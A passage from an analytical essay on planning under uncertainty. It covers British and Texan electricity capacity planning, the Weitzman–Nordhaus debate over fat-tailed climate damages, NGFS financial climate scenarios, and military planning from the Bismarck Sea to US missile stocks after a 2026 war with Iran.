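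National Grid defended its approach by citing cases it had once considered, in which up to 2.8 GW of coal plant closed. It had rejected a suggestion to give these cases probabilities. Two coal stations announced their closure soon afterwards, which National Grid took as proof that such probabilities are arbitrary. The closures support including such cases, which nobody disputed, but a single outcome is weak evidence against a probability.

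The objections are strongest for political choices and weakest for the weather. National Grid accepted that it could calculate weights for cold and warm winters from past records but chose not to. Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise in which planners say only which cases are less likely than others. Planners might state that the cold-winter version of a scenario is less likely than the ordinary version, then choose the amount that does best under the least favourable probabilities consistent with that ranking. This would stop them from treating a rare winter as certain without requiring them to say exactly how rare it is.

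### The rule in 2026

NESO still uses least worst regret but no longer relies on it alone. For the winter of 2027–28, it recommended buying 5.0 GW at the year-ahead auction, 0.4 GW more than the rule gave, and called the addition a risk premium. It first added one the year before, with the support of the Panel of Technical Experts (2025). For 2030–31, it recommended buying 41.4 GW at the four-year-ahead auction.

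The premium results from NESO's gradual move towards using probabilities. NESO now simulates many uncertainties, such as variations in demand and power stations that fail to deliver, around one central case, which leaves fewer separate cases to compare under the rule. It added the premium to keep supplies about as reliable as its earlier recommendations had made them. The panel accepted this as a temporary adjustment and asked for a formal way to set such premiums and better evidence on some inputs, including demand from data centres.

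An ordinary decision rule could justify the extra capacity, but matching last year's reliability is not a decision rule. If risk still falls with capacity as it did in the Imperial College work, adding 0.4 GW has the same effect as valuing unserved energy at about £22,800 per megawatt-hour instead of £17,000. The government set both of its cost figures more than ten years ago. Revising them would either let it justify the higher target openly or show that the extra capacity costs more than it is worth.

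The UK government's *Statutory Security of Supply Report 2025* (2025) describes a consistent record of secure electricity supply and gives NESO's forecast of a 6.1 GW (10%) margin for the following winter. That record is weak evidence about the tail. The panel thinks the greatest danger of a long shortage comes from several spells of dark, windless weather in one winter, and doubts that 34 years of weather records are enough to model the worst of them. The least-worst-regret rule also cannot protect against scenarios that planners leave out. In 2017 the panel noted that a sustained interruption to gas supplies would put the system at severe risk, although officials did not regard this as a concern.

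### Texas in February 2021

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid, also used scenarios. Before each winter, it compared its expected capacity with several combinations of demand and plant failures. The table compares two of these scenarios with what happened, using figures from the federal inquiry, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021).

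| | Base scenario | Most extreme scenario | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak demand (MW) | 57,699 | 67,208 | 76,819, estimated without blackouts |
| Plant out of service (MW) | 8,616 | 13,953 | about 34,000, averaged over two days |
| Capacity to spare (MW) | 16,198 | 1,352 | none |

ERCOT ordered utilities to cut off 20,000 MW of demand to save the grid from collapse. Together with smaller cuts in neighbouring regions, this was the largest deliberate disconnection of customers in American history. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for four days in freezing weather. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the power cuts, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

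ERCOT had no tail scenario that combined all the main risks, and its most extreme scenario was too mild. It had considered very low wind output, which would remove another 5,279 MW, but only alongside ordinary demand and ordinary plant failures. Adding low wind to the most extreme scenario would have shown a shortage of 3,927 MW, only about a fifth of the demand that ERCOT had to cut. Without the cuts, demand would have exceeded the extreme scenario's figure by about 9,600 MW. The larger error was in power station outages, which exceeded the scenario's figure by about 20,000 MW.

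ERCOT estimated a 10% chance that demand would exceed its extreme figure for demand, and a 5% chance that outages would exceed its extreme figure for outages. If the two events were independent, both would happen in only one winter in 200. But the cold that makes people turn up their heating also freezes power stations, wind turbines and gas wells, so the true chance of both must have been higher. ERCOT had also based its ordinary outage figure on the three previous winters, which left out the worst recent example.

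That example was February 2011, when cold weather forced ERCOT and two other utilities in the region to cut off 6,886 MW. Cold weather threatened the grid again in 2014 and 2018. After 2011, ERCOT and the regional reliability body began inspecting 75 to 80 generating units a year for winter readiness. Inspectors could check whether a company followed its own plan, but found it hard to judge whether the plan was good. No rule required plants to withstand a particular temperature, and many owners did not know what temperature theirs could withstand. Before the winter of 2020–21, inspectors worked remotely because of the pandemic, and companies reported unfinished winter preparations at 18 gas-fired units.

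The other hedge was rolling blackouts, in which utilities disconnect areas in turn so that nobody is without power for long. Utilities had designed these for much smaller cuts and struggled to rotate them. Some of the cuts disconnected gas facilities that supplied power stations, which made the shortage worse. Utilities could protect such facilities only if the owners had registered them as critical.

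None of the scenarios ERCOT published ended in blackouts, so its plan would pass even a minimax test based only on them. But ERCOT's own figures, added together, gave a shortage, and it had seen a smaller version of the same failure ten years earlier. On that evidence, Texas misallocated effort before the storm by relying on inspections with no common standard when its planners had reason to expect cold weather to disable many plants at once. However, the planners' stated beliefs would not have justified preparing for 34,000 MW of outages. How much more Texas should have spent depends on the cost of winterising hundreds of plants. Part of the fault also lay outside ERCOT, which did not own the power stations or regulate the gas wells.

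FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021) called for stronger national cold-weather standards that would require owners to adapt existing plants, and design new ones, to run at specified temperatures and in specified wind and precipitation. The Texas utility commission began requiring each company's highest-ranking officer to sign its declaration of winter readiness. A state law passed in June 2021 required power plants to prepare for winter and set fines for companies that failed to comply. ERCOT ordered no rolling blackouts during severe cold in December 2022 and January 2024, although neither cold spell lasted as long as the one in 2021.

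## Climate policy: best-guess damages and the fat-tail argument

Texas had a similar but smaller blackout ten years before the one in 2021. Climate economists have no such precedent, since nobody has seen the world warm by five or ten degrees in a century or two. They have mostly advised governments by estimating the damage from the most likely amount of warming. In 2009 Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued that damage from unlikely amounts of warming could outweigh everything else in the calculation, and that the expected-value rule might then give no usable answer.

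### From a best guess to a carbon price

A carbon price charges people who burn fossil fuels for the harm done by each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists calculate that harm with integrated assessment models, which combine a simple model of the climate with one of the economy. They run a model twice, adding one tonne of emissions the second time. In each run, emissions raise the concentration of greenhouse gases, the gases warm the planet, and the warming reduces economic output. The price is the total difference in output between the two runs over the years, with later losses discounted.

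Two of the steps are especially uncertain. One is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles, for which the UN's climate panel gave a best estimate of 3°C in 2007. The other is the damage function, which converts warming into lost output. DICE, the best-known model, comes from William Nordhaus of Yale, and its 2008 version used

share of output lost = 0.002388T² / (1 + 0.002388T²),

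where T is warming in degrees. This gives a loss of 1% at 2°C, 4% at 4°C and 19% at 10°C. Nordhaus meant it only for small amounts of warming, as Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, acknowledges. According to Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, most models of the time treated the central damage forecast as certain and then varied a few inputs. The few that used probabilities gave them thin tails.

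Using the full distribution raises the price, because damage rises faster than warming. Weitzman's 2011 article compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution of climate sensitivity. Both give a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C, but the chance of more than 10°C is 1.4% with the fat tail and less than one in a million with the thin one. The table applies both distributions to a simple case where damage grows with the square or the cube of warming, and sets the best-guess price at 100. Both distributions follow the same bell curve below 3°C.

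| Climate sensitivity used | Price, damage grows with the square | Price, damage grows with the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, 3°C | 100 | 100 |
| Full distribution, thin tail | 123 | 170 |
| Full distribution, fat tail | 176 | infinite |

By the expected-value rule, a price based on the best guess is therefore too low even under the thin-tailed distribution. The infinite price arises because this simple case puts no limit on damage, which can exceed total world output. Capping the damage would make the price finite, and much of the later argument was about where to set the cap.

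### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's result, which he called the dismal theorem, produces an infinite value without letting anyone lose more than they have. It begins with a standard assumption about utility, the benefit people get from what they consume. If c is consumption, with today's level set to 1, then

U(c) = c^(1 − η) / (1 − η),

where η measures aversion to risk. The value of one extra unit of consumption is c^(−η). With η = 2, a common choice, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99% of it. As consumption approaches zero, the value grows without limit.

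Next, let y be the logarithm of future consumption, so that a collapse means a large negative y. The amount of today's consumption that society should give up for one certain extra unit in the future is

M = β × E[e^(−ηy)],

where β discounts the future. If y follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, then M = β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite. Economists have used this formula in thousands of applications.

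But nobody knows s. Suppose an economist estimates it from n observations, starting from a prior probability density proportional to s^(−k). To forecast y, she has to average over all possible values of s, including large ones. Averaging normal distributions of different widths in this way produces a Student's t distribution, which looks almost like a normal distribution in the middle but has a fat tail. Far out in that tail, the probability density is proportional to |y|^(−(n + k)). More data makes the density fall faster, but it remains a power of |y| however large n is.

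The last step multiplies probability by value at each y and adds up the results. As y becomes more negative, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, as e^(η|y|), while the probability of y shrinks only as a power of |y|, so their product eventually grows without limit. With η = 2 and n + k = 12, the product is about 0.0005 at y = −10, 57 at y = −20 and 200 million at y = −30. The sum therefore has no upper limit, and neither does the expected loss of utility when η is above 1.

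An infinite expected loss makes the expected-value rule unusable. If the expected loss is infinite under every policy, the rule ranks them all equal, including doing nothing. If only one policy makes the expected loss finite, the rule ranks it first even if it costs almost everything society has. Median planning avoids this problem only because it doesn't account for the size of the disaster.

### Putting a limit on the loss

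The theorem is most open to attack in how it treats near-zero consumption. In the last step's figures, consumption at y = −10 is already 1/22,000 of today's, far below what anyone could survive on. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's utility function, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Societies accept tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so Nordhaus concludes that near-zero consumption must be extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

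Weitzman had anticipated this and set a floor on consumption, based on the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. For one person that value is very roughly 100 times yearly consumption, and for civilisation as a whole it might be 1,000 times or more. If the chance of a catastrophe that ends all life is 0.5%, η = 2 and the value is 1,000, Weitzman calculates that people should give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it. With a value of 100, the same formula gives 33%. Both answers are finite, but policymakers could hardly act on a result that depends so heavily on a number nobody can measure.

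In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), the MIT economist Robert Pindyck argues that a fat tail need not strengthen the case for cutting emissions if there is a limit to how valuable an extra unit of consumption can become. He assumes that warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, a much harsher damage function than the one in DICE. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution that both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C of warming this century. He then assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising once warming reaches some limit. The table gives the expected value of an extra unit, calculated from his formulas with η = 2.

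| Warming at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| No limit | 13.0 | infinite |

With a limit of 5°C, the thin tail gives the stronger case for action because it makes moderate warming more likely. In the thin-tailed case, a planner who used only the average warming of 2°C would get a value of 9 and miss nearly a third of the total. So Pindyck's argument does not support planning on a best guess. He thinks a small but significant chance of a catastrophe is enough to justify insuring against it, whatever the exact shape of the tail.

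The thin-tailed column also barely changes once the limit passes 10°C, whereas the fat-tailed column keeps rising. This is close to Weitzman's answer to his critics. He calls the infinity "a side show" and says the important issue is how far the result depends on arbitrary choices. The damage function is another such choice. Weitzman says the standard models would leave greenhouse gases at roughly 700 parts per million. If they stabilise at that level, his fat-tailed distribution gives a 3.2% chance of at least 10°C of eventual warming, and the thin-tailed one gives 0.1%. If η is 2 and this is the only risk, removing the fat-tailed risk is worth about 0.8% of consumption with the DICE loss of 19% at 10°C, and 24% with Pindyck's loss of 91%. If the tail is thin, the figures are 0.02% and 1%. A fat tail matters a great deal only if the damage at high temperatures is also severe, as Weitzman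 says.

### Can evidence set the limit?

Nordhaus uses Antarctic ice cores covering 400,000 years to estimate an upper bound on climate sensitivity. Carbon dioxide and temperature rise and fall together in the cores, partly because warming raises carbon dioxide. A simple regression therefore exaggerates the effect of the gas and gives an upper bound, which Nordhaus estimates at about 11°C. He suggests cutting off the distribution at around 12°C. Weitzman replies that a limit on temperature does not limit the harm, because nobody knows what 10°C of warming would do to human welfare.

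The two also disagreed about how likely extreme warming is. Weitzman averaged 22 published studies' estimates of the warming that has a 5% chance of being exceeded, and got 7°C. After roughly allowing for carbon released by thawing soils and other slow processes, he put the chance of more than 10°C at 5% and of more than 20°C at 1%. Nordhaus objects that averaging the extremes of separate studies overstates the tail, because independent evidence should narrow the combined estimate. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009), Weitzman answers that the studies are rival models rather than repeated measurements of the same thing, and that he would still find the numbers disturbing if the chance of more than 10°C were only 2%. Nordhaus is right about the statistics if the studies are independent, but his method would make the tail too thin if they share the same errors.

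To gauge the economic damage, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1% of cases, mostly because of wars and turmoil in commodity prices. The tail of these falls was too thin to make the expected loss infinite unless risk aversion was unusually high, at about 4. But these figures probably understate how bad a worldwide collapse could be, because countries in the sample could trade with neighbours that were doing better, or receive aid from them.

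### Does the theorem recommend a policy?

Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not include policies. The expected loss can be infinite even when nothing can prevent the worst losses, and in that case the tail should not affect what anyone does. In *Decision making with fat tails*, the economist Richard Tol similarly objects that the theorem shows only that cost-benefit analysis fails in some circumstances, and that Weitzman does not say what to use instead. An arbitrarily high carbon tax would do great harm, because economies cannot do without fossil fuels in the short run.

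Tol instead ran a numerical model many times with different inputs and applied other decision rules to the results. One was a version of minimax regret in which he minimised a high percentile of regret, because the largest possible regret may have no limit when the tail is fat. Under another, he chose the tax that made the tail thinnest. The four rules he used gave carbon prices from $10 to $340 per tonne of carbon, or about $3 to $93 per tonne of carbon dioxide, which is a wide but finite range.

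In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) answers the objection about policy by arguing that cutting emissions does not guarantee anyone a minimum income, because it only makes extreme warming less likely. Several critics had concluded that the theorem was unimportant by considering a society that could set aside a tenth of its consumption today and be certain of having it later. Future consumption could then never fall below that tenth, so an extra unit would have a finite value, and society could use the expected-value rule to find the best amount to save.

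His version of the problem has a finite answer only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1),

where g is the power at which the probability density of extreme warming falls and γ is the power at which damage rises. DICE has γ = 2 and η = 2, so g must be above 3. In one widely cited theoretical distribution g is 2, which means that Nordhaus's own assumptions about damage and risk would lead to an infinite loss. Weitzman's fat-tailed distribution from 2011 has g of about 4 and passes. If γ is 6.7, as Weitzman estimated in 2010, g must be above 7.7 and his distribution fails too.

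Millner concludes that only the objection to the utility function succeeds. He shows that a different function keeps the expected loss finite and, for plausible values, makes policy fairly insensitive to the tail. Choosing that function requires deciding how bad the end of civilisation would be, which is partly an ethical question. Surveys of what people would pay to avoid catastrophe may not settle it. Millner shows that the value to society can be infinite even if every individual's value is finite, because a tiny minority of very risk-averse people can dominate the total.

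### Other catastrophes, and the option of waiting

Climate change is one of several risks of this kind, which limits how much society can spend on it. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, including nuclear terrorism and an uncontrollable virus. If people would pay 10% of GDP to avoid any one of them, paying that much for each of the twelve would take 120% of GDP. Society must therefore spend less on each than a separate study of it would suggest.

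Weitzman lists about half a dozen comparable threats, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems, but thinks climate change is especially worrying. Astronomers know how often large asteroids hit the Earth, for example, so that tail is much better understood. By his rough figures, extreme warming within two centuries is about 10,000 times as likely as a collision with a very large asteroid. He also argues, correctly, that other dangers are no reason to leave the tail out of climate calculations, but this does not answer Pindyck's point about the budget.

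A government that waited for proof that the climate is highly sensitive could then stop emitting carbon dioxide, but it could not quickly bring the concentration back down. Weitzman cites calculations in which the concentration reaches 800 parts per million and all emissions then stop. It would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before the industrial revolution. The staged defences on the Thames also rely on waiting for more information, and they work only if warnings arrive in time.

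Weitzman's own recommendations are modest, in effect a stricter main plan with a hedge added. He wants lower emissions than the standard models imply, more research on extreme outcomes, and contingency plans that might include geoengineering (deliberate intervention to cool the planet). He admits that his argument does not establish how much lower emissions should be.

### Climate scenarios in finance

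Banks and insurers need estimates of climate damage too, because warming can destroy property they have lent against or insured. Many supervisors use scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors. The scenarios separate physical risk (harm from a changing climate) from transition risk (losses from moving away from fossil fuels).

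The projected losses have been mild. Carbon Tracker, a think tank that campaigns on climate risk, calculates in *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* that the scenarios imply average growth of 2.65% a year even as warming reaches 3°C by 2100. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1960, and part of the slowdown may have nothing to do with the climate. At 2.65%, the economy would be about seven times its present size by 2100. Spreading a loss over many decades can make almost any disaster look small. Weitzman notes that a 19% loss of output after two centuries, the DICE figure for 10°C, is equivalent to annual growth of 1.9% instead of 2%.

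These mild figures came after the NGFS had adopted a more pessimistic damage function from *The economic commitment of climate change*, a 2024 study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). In August 2025 the journal *Nature* published two critiques of the study. One found that the results depended heavily on inaccurate economic data for a single country, Uzbekistan. The other argued that the researchers had understated their uncertainty by overlooking that neighbouring regions tend to have similar weather and economic conditions. Pielke, a critic of the study, reports in the post *Too Big to Fail* that correcting the Uzbek data cut the projected damage for 2100 by about two-thirds and left it statistically indistinguishable from zero.

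The researchers retracted the study in December 2025. They told Retraction Watch that they broadly agreed with the criticisms and had corrected the data and methods. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, so the researchers would submit a new version for peer review, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). The researchers still maintain that climate change does substantial economic harm (PIK, 2025).

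On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to bear it in mind when interpreting long-term losses from gradual warming in the latest scenarios. The short-term scenarios, the estimates of damage from extreme weather and nearly all the transition-risk results were unaffected. The NGFS promised an updated method for its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026.

Correcting the Uzbek data lowers the central estimate of damage. Allowing for similarities between neighbouring regions widens the range around that estimate, making both very large and very small losses more plausible. A bank that plans on the best guess would relax after the retraction, but one that plans for the tail has much less reason to, because losses may still be large even when the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

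The scenarios also leave out some of the worst possibilities. The NGFS says its damage estimates omit, among other things, sea-level rise and tipping points such as the collapse of an ice sheet. It also says that the scenarios are not forecasts and that banks remain responsible for their own risk management. A bank that set its capital reserves from the published losses alone would misallocate money, because it would treat known omissions as if they could cost nothing.

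### Tails on both sides

In *Transition risks are also fat-tailed* (Mercure and Baricuatro, November 2026), researchers at the University of Exeter argue that the scenarios also misjudge transition risk. They say modellers usually represent this risk as a sudden rise in the carbon price when governments finally act. Risk estimates then depend on expert judgement about future policy, and the companies that sell them may consult the clients whose risks they are assessing. Mercure and Baricuatro call the result "climate risk washing". This conflict of interest is a good reason to check the estimates, but it does not show how wrong they are.

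Mercure and Baricuatro see the danger coming less from new policy than from technology and war. Chinese electric vehicles are already reducing demand for oil, because of policies China adopted in the 2010s. Governments fight to keep their share of the shrinking market, so gluts alternate with shortages, whereas in a simple market prices would fall and the most expensive producers would close. They cite Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which left even low-cost Gulf producers with oil and gas facilities they could not use. The resulting inflation and high interest rates could cause borrowers far outside the energy industry to default.

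A planner who looks at only one tail can choose the wrong policy. Suppose a fast transition costs 2 and carries a 2% chance of losing 60 through conflict and disrupted energy supplies, while a slow one costs 1 and carries a 3% chance of losing 100 to climate damage. The fast transition is better, with an expected total cost of 3.2 against 4. A planner who ignored the climate tail would compare 3.2 with 1 and choose the slow transition. Ignoring only the transition tail would still lead to the right choice, but the planner would overestimate the fast transition's advantage as 2 instead of 0.8.

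If electric vehicles keep spreading without new policy, a slow transition carries some of the same risk of conflict, so the Exeter argument is not a simple case for going slowly. Adding a 1% chance of losing 60 to the slow option would raise its expected total to 4.6.

Hedges differ in how well they protect against two tails. A bank's capital absorbs losses from either floods or an oil shock, so the bank can hold more of it without first deciding which is more dangerous. A pension fund that sells its oil shares is safer in a glut, but it misses the profits when a war drives prices up, which is also when inflation is likely to hurt its other investments.

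## Military planning: the most likely and the most dangerous enemy action

Military planners cannot treat probabilities as fixed while they compare plans, because the enemy is looking for weak points. If a general leaves one road lightly defended, the enemy may well attack along it, whereas a town that builds a small flood wall does not make a severe flood any more likely. Military planners have also been writing scenarios for longer than most organisations, and the oil company Shell later borrowed the method from them.

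### The likely attack and the dangerous one

The U.S. Army's *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019) lays out the procedure American officers learn for thinking about the enemy. Intelligence staff list the courses of action open to the enemy and rank them. They develop at least two in detail, including the one the enemy is most likely to adopt and the one that would do the most harm. For each, they work out what the enemy would have to do first, such as moving bridging equipment forward, and where scouts should look for it.

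The commander usually makes a hedged central plan, which is built around the most likely enemy action and uses branch plans and a reserve to prepare for the most dangerous one. A branch plan is a ready-made alternative that the force switches to if a particular event occurs. A reserve is troops that the commander keeps out of the opening fight and later sends where they are most needed.

Suppose a commander has to defend two roads and thinks there is an 80% chance that the enemy will use the northern one. The table gives the defenders' casualties under three plans.

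| Plan | Attack from the north | Attack from the south | Expected casualties | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the northern road | 10 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
| Main force north, with a reserve | 20 | 40 | 24 | 40 |
| Equal forces on both roads | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The expected-value rule favours the reserve. Minimax regret does too, because whichever road the enemy takes, the reserve leads to at most 10 more casualties than the best plan for that road. Minimax, which compares plans only by their worst outcomes, favours equal forces. The same two rules that support the hedge in the flood example therefore support the Army's practice.

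But the two labels do not match any of these rules. Staff pick the most likely course by probability alone and the most dangerous by harm alone, so they can miss a course that matters more than either. Suppose a frontal attack has a 65% chance and would cause 10 casualties, a flank attack has a 30% chance and would cause 50, and a landing in the rear has a 5% chance and would cause 100. The flank attack accounts for 15 of the 26.5 expected casualties, but it is neither the most likely course nor the most dangerous. A reserve partly makes up for this, because the commander can also send it against an attack the staff did not develop in detail.

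### When the enemy chooses

In *Military Decision and Game Theory*, Haywood (1954) compared American military doctrine with the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of games. The doctrine required commanders to choose the course with the greatest promise of success given what the enemy could do, rather than what the enemy intended to do. Haywood considered the doctrine conservative. It closely resembles minimax, and he used game theory to analyse the risk a commander takes by departing from it.

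One of Haywood's two cases comes from early 1943, when Japan was about to send a troop convoy from Rabaul to Lae in New Guinea. Bainbridge (2016) recounts in *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* that the Americans knew from radio intercepts where the convoy would start, where it was going and when. They did not know whether it would sail north or south of New Britain. General George Kenney, who commanded the Allied air forces, had to concentrate his search aircraft on one side. The weather was worse to the north, so finding the convoy there would take longer. Haywood scored each combination of convoy route and search area by the number of days Kenney's aircraft would have for bombing the ships.

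| Kenney's search | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south | Fewest days |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| South | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A northern search guaranteed at least two days of bombing and a southern search only one, so the minimax choice for the Allies was to search north. The Japanese wanted as few days of bombing as possible. They risked at most two days by sailing north and three by sailing south, so their cautious choice was also north. Neither side could have done better by changing only its own choice. Both went north, and Allied aircraft sank all eight transports and four of the eight escorting destroyers.

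Suppose Kenney had treated the convoy's route as a matter of odds, like the weather. If p is the chance that it sails south, a southern search gives an average of 1 + 2p days of bombing, which beats the northern search's two days whenever p is above one half. He would then have searched south if he thought that route more likely. But if the Japanese had expected that, they could have sailed north and faced one day of bombing instead of two. Minimax is more reasonable against an opponent than against a river because an opponent can respond to a plan fitted to the likely case by choosing the unlikely one.

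However, the case does not prove that minimax is better than expected value. Whichever side Kenney searched, sailing north was at least as good for the Japanese as sailing south. If he had worked that out, he would have put p close to zero, and he would also have sent his aircraft north under the expected-value rule.

Haywood's other case was General Omar Bradley's decision in August 1944 about four spare divisions near Avranches in Normandy, where a German attack might cut off the American forces that had broken through. Bradley could use the divisions to defend the gap, send them east to help surround the Germans, or hold them in reserve for a day. He kept them in reserve, and when the Germans attacked and the gap held without the extra troops, he sent them east. Waiting risked little because he would soon know what the enemy had chosen. A commander who knows the enemy's orders may not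 need even that caution, because he can choose the best reply. *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, published in *Operations Research* more than three decades after Haywood's paper appeared there, revisited the paper because facts revealed in the meantime bore on its central argument.

Secrecy affects the two-roads example in the same way. Let q be the chance that the enemy discovers the commander's deployment and attacks where it is weakest. Expected casualties are 28 + 72q with everyone in the north, 24 + 16q with a reserve, and 35 with the force divided equally. The reserve is the best plan until q reaches about 69%. Beyond that, the commander should divide the force equally, even though the enemy normally prefers the northern road.

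### How many wars at once?

Generals can move a reserve in hours, but new warships and aircraft take many years to build, so defence ministries must decide well in advance which wars to prepare for. The Pentagon does this with a force planning construct, a statement of which wars its forces must be able to fight and how many at once. CSBA, a Washington think tank, describes it as a way to translate strategy into spending priorities.

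In 1993 the Pentagon adopted a two-war standard, which required forces able to win two major regional wars that began at nearly the same time, with Iraq and North Korea as the model enemies. In 2001 the Bush administration replaced this with a requirement to defend the United States, deter attacks in four regions, defeat attackers in two of them at once and win decisively in one. For the 2010 review, the Pentagon examined three sets of scenarios, each with several operations under way together, according to the Government Accountability Office. The 2018 and 2022 strategies prioritized war with one major power while deterring others elsewhere.

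The January 2026 strategy keeps the two-conflict construct but shifts the second conflict to allies, according to *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In *Simultaneity*, Montgomery reads this as an admission that the United States cannot realistically plan to fight two major wars at once, and notes that it knowingly accepted risk in Europe and the Middle East. The United States was at war with Iran 36 days after the Pentagon issued the strategy.

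The two-war standard requires forces that are good enough in a demanding case, even though two wars at once has never been the most likely one. This is closer to robust satisficing than to planning for the most likely case. Defenders of the standard can point out that wars are not independent, because a country that can fight only one gives a second opponent a reason to attack once the first war starts. McBrien (2026), in *Trump Administration Releases 2026 National Defense Strategy*, notes that the 2026 strategy has a section on this "simultaneity problem".

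A plan for two wars can be cautious about the number of wars but optimistic about their length. According to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, planners in the 1990s expected their two wars to be relatively short, so they needed far fewer missiles than for a war with the Soviet Union. At the same daily rate, a single 200-day war would use two and a half times as many missiles as two 40-day wars combined, so forces sized for two short wars could still run out of ammunition in one long war.

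### Assumptions and capabilities

RAND developed a method for finding weak points of this kind. *Assumption-based planning* (Dewar, 1993), a report for the US Army, described the method, and Dewar's later book of the same name sets out five steps. Planners first list the assumptions behind a plan. Second, they look for assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan would have to change if they failed, and vulnerable to some plausible event. Third, they choose signposts, which are early signs that an assumption is failing. Fourth, they take shaping actions to help the assumption hold. Fifth, they take hedging actions in case it fails anyway.

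The load-bearing assumption behind American missile stocks was that wars would be short. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 was one signpost, and its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a much clearer one. A hedge might have been a larger stock or spare production capacity. Assumption-Based Planning is good for exposing assumptions that planners have stopped noticing. But it does not require an estimate of how likely an assumption is to fail, so it provides no basis for deciding how much to spend on the hedge.

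Another RAND analyst, Paul Davis, developed capabilities-based planning, which is meant to keep plans from depending on any one war. Analysts vary the conditions of a conflict, such as the warning time, the size of the enemy force, access to allied bases and the length of the fighting. They test each mix of forces against combinations of these conditions to see where it fails, then choose among the mixes within a fixed budget. The Pentagon adopted the idea in its 2001 review, which focused on how an adversary might fight rather than who it might be. The fixed budget is essential because almost any weapon would be useful in some imaginable war, so without a spending limit or a named enemy, a military service could justify nearly anything it wanted to buy.

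The Pentagon has had trouble doing this sort of analysis honestly. In a monograph on its use of scenarios, Fitzsimmons argues that uncertainty, complexity and the department's bureaucratic habits together undermine the process. GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019) found similar problems in how the services used the department's shared scenarios. The services struggled to agree on a common starting point, their analyses largely supported the forces they already had, and the department had no way to compare competing options.

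Service officials told GAO that they typically did not test how sensitive their results were to the assumptions, or explore alternatives, unless senior leaders ordered them to. They were reluctant to do or share "boundary-pushing analyses" for fear of jeopardising their own forces, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon calls for 'urgent change,' but lacks strategic analysis process*. Senior leaders therefore had no reliable way to find out how much money went to the wrong place, which is serious for an organisation that uses scenarios to justify its budget. The findings do not include an estimate of that amount.

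### Missile stocks for short wars

The war with Iran tested the assumption about how long a war would last. It began on 28 February 2026 and paused for a ceasefire after 39 days, during which American forces struck more than 13,000 targets. Missile stocks are classified, but CSIS's *Last Rounds?* estimates them from budget documents, and Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* compares the losses with past orders. The table covers the Tomahawk and JASSM missiles, which attack distant targets, and the Patriot, which intercepts incoming missiles and aircraft.

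| Missile | Used in 39 days | Share of prewar stock | Average US order per year | Years of orders used up | Stock back to prewar level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | over 1,000 | about a third | 86 | about 12 | late 2030 |
| Patriot | 1,060–1,430 | 45–61% | 225 | about 5–6 | after May 2029 |
| JASSM | about 1,100 | about a third | nearly 500 | about 2 | within a year |

The estimate of Patriot use is from CSIS, as reported in *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026). The same source reports that American forces fired 190–290 of about 360 THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at higher altitude than Patriot does. CSIS considers THAAD the most critical shortage because the stock is small and nothing else does the same job.

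American forces used roughly the same number of Tomahawks and JASSMs, but the Air Force had been ordering JASSMs steadily for years, so new ones were already on the way. The Navy had bought Tomahawks in small numbers, and most of the replacements will have to come from orders it has only now requested.

CSIS judged that the United States had enough missiles for any plausible course of the war with Iran. Within a week, Iran's drone launches fell by 83% and its ballistic missile launches by 90%. Once Iranian air defences were gone, American aircraft could switch from JASSMs at $2.6 million each to guided bombs at less than $100,000. A stock meant for a short regional war had therefore lasted through the opening phase of one. The danger was that the United States might be left with too few missiles for a larger war, particularly with China, whose air defences would make short-range bombs much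 harder to use.

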